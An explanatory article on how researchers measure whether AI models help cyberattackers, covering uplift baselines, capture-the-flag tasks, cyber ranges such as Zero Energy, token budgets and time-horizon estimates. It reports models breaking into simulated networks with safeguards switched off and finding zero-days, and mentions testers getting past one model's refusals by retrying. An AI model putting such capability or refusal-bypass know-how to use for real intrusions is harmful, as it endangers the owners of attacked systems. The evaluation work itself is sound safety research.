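# How researchers measure whether AI helps cyberattackers: peak performance and scalable access

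## What does it mean to say that AI helps a cyberattacker?

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into a computer system without permission, usually to steal from it, spy on it or damage it. Much of the work is reading, writing and programming, and large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, do all of these well. They also work as agents, which take a goal, run commands on a computer, check the results and try again, for hours if necessary. AI companies, government bodies and research institutes therefore test how much these systems help attackers. The results influence which models a company releases, to whom, and with what restrictions.

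Researchers want to know what the best AI system can do under the best conditions, and what help many attackers can get cheaply and without anyone's permission. To measure either, they first have to decide what counts as help.

### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is the usual word for the improvement in an attacker's results that is due to AI. It is measured against a baseline, which is what the same attacker could do without AI. The baseline is rarely zero, because attackers already have search engines, published descriptions of known software flaws, and programs that scan networks or hunt for bugs automatically. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only the gain beyond what such conventional tools make possible. Its measure is the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it.

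Suppose that a model working alone solves 80 out of 100 security exercises. Trained attackers solve 75 with ordinary tools, and equally trained attackers who also have the model solve 78. The uplift is three exercises, a ratio of 1.04. Beginners solve 5 of the same exercises without the model and 35 with it, an uplift of 30 exercises and a ratio of 7. A researcher could not have calculated either uplift from the model's own score. The beginners with the model also did much worse than the model alone. This can happen when people ask for the wrong thing or fail to recognise a right answer, and the gap closes once they can hand the whole job to the model. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues want every study to test people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Without the AI-alone condition, a researcher cannot tell collaboration from a person passing on the AI's answer.

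The ratio can also mislead. A rise from 1 per cent to 5 gives a ratio of 5, while a rise from 50 per cent to 90 gives only 1.8, though the second adds ten times as many successes. If unaided people never succeed, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, however, the unaided group may score zero by chance. If one beginner in twenty could do the task unaided, a group of twenty would still have no successes about a third of the time.

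Not everyone means the same thing by "uplift". Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe human uplift studies as measuring how AI affects human performance relative to a status quo. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists contradictory usages among leading organisations, including OpenAI's occasional use of "uplift" for the difference between one model version and the next. A difference between models does not show whether any attacker does better.

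The choice of baseline can change the answer as much as the choice of model. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) suggest several baselines for cybersecurity: specialised software, one person using that software, or a large team using it. They would compare an AI with human experts if the concern is that it could attack on its own, and with existing bug-finding programs if the concern is a single skill such as bug-finding. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses attackers who make little or no use of AI as its baseline. This is the right comparison for measuring what AI as a whole has added, but it overstates what a new model adds if attackers already use earlier ones.

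### Attacks and attackers

Security specialists describe an intrusion as an attack chain, a sequence of stages the attacker must complete. The version from Lockheed Martin, a defence company, has seven stages. The attacker researches the target (reconnaissance), prepares a harmful program or file (weaponisation), gets it to the target, perhaps by e-mail (delivery), uses a flaw to run it (exploitation), secures a lasting foothold (installation), controls the compromised machine remotely (command and control), and finally steals, alters or destroys what they came for (actions on objectives). Help at one stage may be worth little if the attacker gets stuck at the next. For example, a perfectly written deceptive e-mail is little use to someone who wouldn't know what to do once inside the network.

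Researchers also sort attackers into tiers, commonly novices, people with technical training, professional criminals and states, but the divisions vary. In a January 2024 assessment, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency, used three tiers and put organised criminals in the same tier as moderately capable states and the companies that sell to them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of a report it wrote with the research institute RAND, describes a scale from opportunistic criminals to highly resourced states. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* uses five levels of attacker capacity.

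The tiers matter because the same tool helps some attackers more than others. NCSC's 2024 assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, forecast the largest gain for the least skilled group, in phishing and other ways of deceiving people, but marked it "from low base". Novices could therefore improve a lot at this and still be poor attackers. The assessment forecast no gain for the same group in moving from one machine to another inside a network. The tiers differ in access as well as skill. In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* predicted that only highly capable states would have the money, data and expertise to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations in the near term, and that most other groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

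### Four kinds of evidence

The most common test is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle that the model solves by finding a hidden string of characters, called the flag. Success is easy to check, and testers can run many puzzles of varying difficulty to see whether a model has particular skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) pointed out in April 2026 that even expert-level puzzles test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack involves dozens of linked steps across many machines.

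A cyber range comes closer to that. It is a simulated computer network where a model can safely attempt a whole attack, which shows whether it can keep a long operation going, using what it learned at one step in the next. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. A range without human defenders doesn't show what would happen if somebody noticed the intruder partway through.

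Neither test involves a human attacker, but human trials do. In the trial that Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran for AISI, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, about half of the 157 participants had AI tools and the rest did not. When AI access is assigned at random, a difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce is evidence that the AI caused it. This holds only if the trial runs as designed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns of control groups that quietly use AI anyway and of models that change during the study. Even a well-run trial measures uplift only for particular people, tasks and models, and the models soon go out of date.

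Incident reports come from companies that watch for misuse of their products, from victims of attacks and from government agencies. Of the four, only incident reports can show real attackers using AI on real targets. But attackers hide what they do, so the known cases may differ from the rest. Incidents also have no control group, so an investigator may establish that a criminal used a chatbot without learning whether the attack would have succeeded just as well without it.

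### New attacks and more attacks

AI can help attackers in different ways. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, separates capability uplift from throughput uplift. Capability uplift improves attackers' skills, so that more of them can launch sophisticated attacks. Throughput uplift increases the scale and speed of attacks. The paper lists new threats from autonomous systems as a further risk. It makes these distinctions as part of a larger attempt to estimate how AI changes the resources needed for each stage of an attack.

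The kind of uplift a tool gives depends on who uses it. A program that finds and exploits a known flaw in ten minutes might save a professional an afternoon of work, but it lets a novice do something they could not have done however long they spent. Greater speed can also give attackers a new capability, because a small gang cannot in practice carry out an attack that would take it three years.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses different categories, volume uplift and target uplift. Volume uplift compares the total number of attempts (attempts per attacker times the number of attackers) with and without AI, as a ratio. If AI doubles the attempts per attacker and increases the number of attackers by 50%, volume uplift is 3. Some of the added attackers may have been unable to attack at all without AI, so volume uplift can include capability uplift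 as well as throughput. Target uplift describes groups that used to attack small victims and can now attack larger and perhaps better-defended ones, and the paper has no simple equation for it. For espionage groups at the top of the capacity scale, the paper's models estimated fewer attacks with current AI than without it. Nobody has counted the attacks to check these estimates, but they are a reason not to assume that AI always increases attack volume.

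Throughput uplift is currently the easier of the two to find in practice. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency with which hostile groups pursue their goals, and unlikely to change the goals themselves.

### Peak performance and scalable access

Goldstein and Sastry propose an order for investigating any suspected misuse of AI. The first stage, plausibility, is to find out whether the system can do the harmful thing even once. Testers usually do this by playing the part of an attacker. One success is enough to establish plausibility, but a failure does not rule it out, because a better prompt, an extra tool or another try might have worked. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem.

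The next stage is performance, meaning how well, reliably, cheaply and easily the system does the task, and whether it beats the alternatives. Goldstein and Sastry argue that if a system is expensive and unreliable and produces malware no better than what attackers already have, the threat is probably small, even though the misuse is technically possible. The last stage is observed use, meaning what people actually do with the system, who they are and how often they do it. Experts are bad at predicting this. Goldstein and Sastry recall that US government analysts in the 1980s feared that publishing encryption source code would let the Soviets into American networks, but instead criminals used encryption to hide.

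Peak performance and scalable access cover different parts of this scheme. Peak performance is the most a system achieves under favourable conditions, such as expert setup, a large budget, many attempts or safeguards switched off. (Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests or banning accounts.) It covers plausibility and the top end of performance. Scalable access is help that works consistently, costs little and is available to many people without special skill or permission. It covers the rest of the performance stage and also requires that attackers can get hold of the system, which no score measures. Neither term covers observed use, because people may ignore a cheap and capable tool or use it in ways nobody tested.

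A system can have high peak performance without giving attackers scalable access. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest range in every completed run. The range had stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, so the result is strong evidence of high peak performance. But AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so ordinary OpenAI customers do not have the system it tested. AISI cautions that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged, as in public deployment.

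The opposite case is unremarkable help that almost anyone can get. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports NCSC's account of attackers who run freely available hacking software on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. According to NCSC, these attackers exploit weaknesses that are not new, and the tools give the typical attacker no new capabilities. The tools are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect. Yet they work fast, search exhaustively and cost little to run at scale, and NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Because defenders notice noisy attacks more easily, NCSC's account may overrepresent crude ones. Still, a test of the hardest task these tools can do would have missed most of what makes them useful to criminals.

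The gap between peak performance and scalable access can close quickly. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, tested a publicly available coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges from the earlier RAND trial. Nearly all participants in that trial had failed the harder challenges, even those who had help from 2025 chatbots. The agent, running on models current in April 2026, solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. This suggests that a capability most people recently lacked is now widely accessible, at least against targets without active defenders. The researchers ran the agent themselves, although their instructions required no real knowledge of security. The result is therefore direct evidence about price and speed, but only indirect evidence about how well a novice would do.

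## How do testers find the most a model can do?

A test of peak performance gives a model every reasonable advantage and records how far it gets. Testers want a high estimate because people who misuse a model after its release have months to work out how to get more from it, while a tester may have only days. For example, AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI launched the model the following week. If the estimate is too low, a developer may release a model with weaker restrictions than it needs, whereas restrictions that are too strong can be loosened later. A developer cannot tighten the restrictions on an open-weight model after releasing it, because anyone may already have downloaded its parameters.

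### Building a peak test

If every model fails a task, or every model solves it, the task cannot show which model is stronger. Testers therefore need tasks that range from easy to hard, and they usually rate difficulty by the experience or time a human would need. They also need an outcome that is easy to check. In long tasks, they count intermediate steps so that a failed attempt still shows how far the model got.

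A language model by itself only produces text. To let it attack a simulated network, testers must place it inside a program, often called a scaffold, that runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the results. Elicitation is the effort testers put into the scaffold and its tools, instructions and budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the setup for AISI's range The Last Ones. The setup combined a standard agent design and security tools with software that condenses the record of earlier work so that long attempts can continue.

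Testers have to judge how much elicitation is enough, and a low score can reflect their work as well as the model's ability. When AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones, it made no special effort to tune its setup to the open models, and it reported that it had probably underestimated their maximum performance slightly as a result.

The token budget also has a large effect on performance. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of an English word on average. AISI has allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its first two ranges, found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that the person running the model needed no particular technical skill to do this.

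Models also behave partly at random, so one attempt is a poor test. If a model has a 30% chance of completing a range on each try, a single attempt would fail 70% of the time, but ten independent attempts would include at least one success about 97% of the time. Even ten failures don't prove inability, since a model with a 25% chance on each try would fail all ten about 6% of the time. Peak performance depends on whether the model succeeded at all, while the average over all attempts is a better guide to reliability.

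Safeguards make it harder to measure what a model can do. If a model refuses a task, testers learn that the refusal training worked, but not whether the model could have done the task. Developers can give testers a version with the safeguards disabled. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, refused only occasionally when AISI tested it, and AISI got past the refusals by trying again. Measuring ability separately also makes sense because safeguards can fail, and developers need to know how much depends on them.

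### Single skills and small networks

AISI has tested AI models' cyber capabilities since 2023 and has had to build harder tests as the models improved. It started by asking chatbots questions, moved on to tasks that each test a particular skill, and then built cyber ranges.

The narrow tasks cover skills such as finding software flaws, working out what a compiled program does, and breaking weak encryption. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a set of 70 tasks at four levels. Eighteen are for a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst who knows little about security. Twenty-five are for an apprentice with roughly one to three years of experience in the field, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight for an expert with more than ten.

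No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate at that level for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did about as well. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's expert-level averages as 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The two figures for Mythos Preview differ by 4.4 percentage points, more than the 2.8 points between it and GPT-5.5, so these scores do not establish which of the two was better. Both scored well above the other two models.

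The Last Ones tests whether a model can combine such skills. The range has about 20 machines in four sections, and each attempt starts with access to the network. AISI groups its 32 steps into nine milestones. AISI estimated in the original paper that a human expert would need 14 hours, but raised the estimate to 20 in later posts, so any comparison with human speed on this range is approximate.

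The original paper tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for the oldest model, GPT-4o, to 9.8 for the newest, Claude Opus 4.6. The best single attempt at any token budget completed 22 steps, or 69% of the total. AISI estimated that an expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole range, so the attempt covered only about 43% of the work measured in human time. Step counts on this range therefore overstate how close an attempt that stalls two-thirds of the way through came to finishing.

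In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, as many as the best single attempt in the earlier paper. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 with the same budget of 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, and AISI expected it to get further with a larger budget.

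AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, twice the earlier version's success rate. This is weak evidence of improvement, because a gap this wide would appear by chance in more than a third of such comparisons even if the two versions were equally able. Stronger evidence comes from Cooling Tower, AISI's seven-step simulation of an attack on an industrial control system. The newer checkpoint completed it in three of ten attempts, and no model had completed it before. AISI concluded that its estimate of the best available capability can change without a new model release.

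Cooling Tower also shows how easy it is to misread a failure. The first version of Mythos Preview did not complete the range because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the test revealed little about its skill at attacking industrial equipment. Any long task has the same problem. A model may stop because it lacks the security knowledge for the next step or because it has lost track of its plan, and AISI notes that the number of steps completed does not show which.

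### Zero Energy

Both of these ranges contained deliberate weaknesses for the model to find, but AISI built its next test, Zero Energy, without any. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, says the test is meant to show whether a model can discover and use an unintended route through a company network. The designers worked through the likely threats in advance, and experts reviewed the security design.

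The simulated network belongs to a fictional company with sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research areas, automated protection on its machines and other common defences. The model is given only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research area, and it has no internet access or human help. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, which it intended to stay difficult for some time. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build it, and NCSC took part in the design review.

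AISI tested three OpenAI models, and two of them solved the range the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated equipment fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed in every run. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that AISI had expected the range to go unsolved for much longer.

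| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs solved | none | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time per solve | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost per solve | – | $429 | $168 |

The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. A typical run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much. The median run used 73.1 million tokens. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some news coverage compared the five hours the model took to complete the range with the five months AISI spent building it. That comparison does not show how the model performs relative to a human attacker.

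The models also worked in ways AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. The Last Ones had a prepared solution, so a model could finish it by recognising known weaknesses and applying known methods in the right order, which would not have been enough in Zero Energy.

Still, the network was an easier target than a real one in several ways. No security team monitored it, so the result does not show whether the models could have avoided detection, kept their access or done damage. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further limits from the technical report. One built-in Windows protection was off because it did not work well inside the simulation, and the systems lacked updates released from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no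 cloud services and no real users. Its size could have made the attack harder or easier, because a small network gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through.

A misconfiguration also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but in AISI's view they effectively began as an attacker who already has a foothold. Nobody planted the error, so the models still found their own route. But the network was weaker than the one the reviewers had examined, and the result is much better evidence about what the models can do inside a network than about whether they can break into one. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and another inside.

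### Why AISI calls the result a floor

AISI nevertheless describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". When a model solves a range in every completed run, testers cannot tell how much harder a network it could have handled. AISI says that Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones, but it cannot quantify the difference.

Zorz reports AISI's view that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could also raise performance. AISI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that failed, might likewise have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. In a peak test, testers try to estimate the most a model can do, but the result is a lower bound because they can never show that they have tried the best possible setup.

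The result is "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do in an environment like this one with their safeguards off. It is not a floor on the danger to real networks, because the test had no defenders and gave the models a head start, and their chance of success against a real company with a security team could be much lower.

Solving Zero Energy every time also means that the range no longer separates the strongest models from one another, a problem known as saturation. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* reports that many tests of specific cyber skills are starting to saturate. One remedy is to update the tests with new material. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test based on known software flaws, but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The perfect score was a poor guide to how the model would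 do on new problems, perhaps partly because older flaws are more likely to have appeared in its training material.

### Irregular's tests on real products

Irregular, the security company, tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a suite of challenges that uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware instead of a simulated company. Each challenge sets a security objective that Irregular can verify, but Irregular doesn't plant a flaw or prepare a solution. Some challenges may require the model to find a previously unknown flaw, and others to use a known flaw in a realistic system. Irregular sorts the challenges into four tiers by predicted difficulty.

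Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the product of a joint project with OpenAI, gives the following scores.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | none solved | none solved |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol, but failed on more than 60% of them. Irregular had sorted the challenges into tiers by how difficult it expected them to be, but the tiers did not predict the models' results very well. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Challenges that are hard for a person, or look hard in advance, may not be hard for a model. The Elite tier could be misjudged for the same reason,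 although so far its challenges have been hard for both models, as Irregular expected.

During the tests, GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the people who could fix them, in widely used software and mobile devices. A capture-the-flag score cannot show that a model can find unknown flaws, because the puzzle's designer already knows the answer. Some of the test conditions still favoured the model. In one case, Irregular had turned off a layer of protection that ordinary users have, so the flaw alone would not have allowed a complete attack on them.

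Irregular concluded that the capabilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with AISI's finding that the same model broke into a hardened network in every completed run. The likeliest explanation is that the two mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy was a well-designed network of many connected systems, where one overlooked weakness may be enough, and it contained at least one configuration error. A single product that its makers have spent years securing may offer no such opening. OpenAI's top rating for cyber capability, "Critical", covers both kinds of target. A model qualifies if it can either produce working zero-day attacks on many hardened real-world systems or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI's result is relevant mainly to the second condition, and the unsolved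 Elite tier to the first.

Irregular's CyScenarioBench is more like AISI's ranges, with ten long scenarios in which a model must plan an operation, adapt as circumstances change and recover from its own errors. Irregular builds each scenario around an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and the conditions each step depends on, so that testers can score more than one path. GPT-6 Astra's attempts succeeded 59% of the time on average, but it succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios, which is the better measure of peak performance.

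Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* argues that testers need whole scenarios because models often do well on separate tasks but fail to put them in sequence. It concludes that tests of separate tasks underestimate operational risk. But the failures it describes suggest that these tests overestimate it, because a model that can do each task but can't combine them will look more dangerous on separate tasks than it is in a full operation.

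Irregular also ran 22 short tasks, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once. It averaged 100% both in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, where GPT-5.6 Sol had averaged 94% and 85%. In evasion, which matters most when somebody is watching the network, the two models scored almost the same, at 52% and 51%. Zero Energy had no security team, so its results cannot show whether weak evasion would have stopped the attack.

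### What a peak result establishes

Success in a test as demanding as Zero Energy is enough to show that current AI can carry out such attacks, and a developer can decide on restrictions without waiting to see one. Because of the capability elicitation problem that Goldstein and Sastry describe, testers can't tell from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy or from the unsolved Elite tier what a better scaffold or a larger budget would have achieved.

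A peak result for one developer's model also doesn't show how well other developers' models would do. Thesis9 noted in December 2026 that Zero Energy couldn't be used to compare companies directly, because AISI had run it only on OpenAI's models. AISI expects to test other developers' models on it. In the spring results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and another company's Mythos Preview scored within a few points of each other on expert-level tasks, which is a reason not to assume that OpenAI has a long lead.

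Most importantly, a peak test leaves out the human attacker. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help an attacker, so the Zero Energy results give no estimate of uplift.

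## How reliable, fast and cheap is a successful attempt?

A peak test can show that a model can carry out an attack. An attacker would also want to know how often it succeeds, how long it takes and how much it costs. These quantities affect one another. A more reliable model makes each success cheaper, but someone who can afford ten attempts can accept a less reliable one.

### One success and dependable success

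Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.2 and k = 10, this is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, so a model that fails four times out of five will usually succeed at least once in ten tries. The chance that all k attempts succeed is p^k, here 0.2^10, or about one in ten million.

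| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | about 1 in 10 million |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 80% | almost 100% | 11% |
| 95% | almost 100% | 60% |

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a failed attempt wastes only time and money, so the middle column is the relevant one. On a monitored network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, and the attacker may not get another. An attacker with many possible victims can ignore individual failures. Someone who tries the same attack once on each of a thousand similar companies, with a 20% chance of success each time, can expect about 200 successes.

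The formula overstates the value of retrying when a model keeps failing for the same reason. Suppose a model always solves two of ten tasks and never solves the other eight. Its average success rate is 20%, but after ten attempts at each task it will still have solved only two. Testers therefore have to repeat each task several times before they can say what further attempts would achieve.

A perfect record does not prove perfect reliability either. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, but a model with a true success rate of about 74% would have a 2.5% chance of doing the same. That rate is the lower end of the usual two-sided 95% confidence interval, so the result is compatible with a model that fails roughly one time in four. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 out of 11, the lower end is about 72%. AISI would need almost 370 successes in a row to raise the lower end to 99%. At GPT-6.2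 Astra's median cost of $168 a run, those runs would cost more than $60,000 and would establish reliability on only one network.

A success rate is even more uncertain when some attempts succeed and others fail. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

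Running several attempts at once can also save time. By Constantin's figures, someone who started all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy together and stopped the rest when the fastest finished would have had a result in about a third of the median time, for roughly $600. The median run time therefore overstates how long someone who can afford parallel runs would have to wait.

### How a time horizon works

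A success rate means little without knowing roughly how hard the tasks were. A time horizon combines the two by measuring difficulty as the time a human expert would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the research non-profit METR, described the method for software work, and other researchers have since applied it to cyberattacks.

Researchers first time human experts on each task, or ask experts to estimate how long it would take. They run the model on the same tasks and record whether it succeeds. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so the researchers fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results. One way to write this curve is

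P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where P is the model's chance of success, t is the expert's time on the task, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals H, the chance is one half, so H is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which the curve passes through 80%, which works out at H × 4^(−1/β).

If H is two hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes, and the model has a 20% chance of completing a task that takes an expert eight hours. A gentler curve would make the 80% horizon even shorter. METR's paper found that 80% horizons were much shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at a similar rate, as expected if the curves shift towards longer tasks without changing shape much.

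A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours. The model might finish such a task in five minutes or take all day.

The method needs tasks of very different lengths. If a model solves all of them or none, researchers cannot tell where its curve falls. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* therefore combined five datasets, with tasks ranging from terminal commands that take an expert under a minute to puzzles that take several hours. A follow-up, *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025), put the 50% horizon at six minutes for mid-2025 models, with a doubling time of about five months. It presents such figures as a trend that policymakers can easily understand, not as a final judgment about risk.

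The human times are uncertain too. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) took its human times from teams in a hacking competition, and its horizon estimates changed with the share of top teams it counted as experts. If researchers count only the fastest teams, every task gets a shorter human time and the same model gets a shorter horizon. The doubling time is less sensitive to this choice, because halving every human time would halve every model's horizon without changing the growth rate.

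### AISI's estimates

AISI calculates its horizons from its narrow cyber tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It focuses on the 80% threshold, which is closer to dependable success than 50%. It estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite and the model has the same token budget.

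In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the leading models was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. The newer estimate measures growth from late 2024, when models trained to reason at length before answering first appeared. It relies on only a few models, but leaving out any one of them keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate data on software tasks, which makes it less likely that the trend is peculiar to AISI's own tasks.

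Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either doubling rate predicted. The six longest tasks in AISI's suite take an expert eight to 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt within that limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it.

Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about five doublings, or nearly two years at 4.7 months each. Mythos Preview came about seven months after Sonnet 4.5. The comparison exaggerates the jump because Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest model at cyber tasks when it came out, but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it. AISI could not tell from two models whether progress had permanently sped up.

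AISI also could not tell how far the two models had beaten the trend. To place the 80% point on a curve, researchers need tasks that the model sometimes fails, and AISI had almost none left. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons at all. The estimates also predate the Astra models, so they cannot show whether the pace has changed again since the spring.

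The token limit keeps old and new results comparable, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what the models can do. AISI also found that recent models gain more from large token budgets than older ones do, so the limit may also understate how fast models are improving.

### The Lyptus study

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, ran a similar study with ten professional security experts and 291 tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the 50% horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. It grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to roughly three hours in 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, each given two million tokens per task.

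Lyptus's three hours and AISI's 16 minutes aren't directly comparable, because Lyptus used a 50% threshold, a different set of tasks and stronger models. The doubling times are easier to compare, and Lyptus's 5.7 months is not far from AISI's pre-Mythos estimate of 4.7 months. The two groups chose their tasks separately, so the agreement is fairly good evidence that horizons were doubling about twice a year, at least on tasks of this kind.

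Lyptus then gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens, and its horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. The researchers took this as a sign that they were still underestimating progress. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, they reran only the tasks the model had failed. Those tasks therefore got a second attempt as well as a larger budget, and no solved task could become a failure.

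The second attempt could account for much of the rise. On a curve with β = 1, one retry at the same budget would raise the 50% horizon about 2.4-fold, from 3.1 hours to 7.5, if the two attempts were independent. Attempts at the same task rarely are, so the real effect of retrying was probably smaller. Even so, the rise to 10.5 hours does not isolate the effect of the extra tokens. Retrying only the failures does resemble what a user would do in practice, since a user has no reason to rerun an attack that has already worked.

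### What a larger budget buys

AISI's study of seven models on its first two ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found that performance rose log-linearly with the token budget, so each tenfold increase in tokens let a model complete roughly the same number of additional steps. The size of that gain differed from model to model. AISI saw no levelling off at 100 million tokens, the largest budget it tried.

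This relationship means that each additional step takes more tokens than the last. If going from one million tokens to ten million gains a model four steps, gaining the next four means going from ten million to 100 million, an increase ten times as large. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, because The Last Ones has only 32 steps and some are much harder than others.

Readers therefore need to know the token budgets behind two scores to compare them. Suppose one model averages 10 steps with 10 million tokens and another averages 13 with 100 million. If the first model gains five steps for every tenfold increase in tokens, it would average 15 at the larger budget, two more than the second. Testers can avoid the problem by giving both models the same budget or by publishing how each model's score changes with budget. A standard correction would not work, because extra tokens help some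 models more than others.

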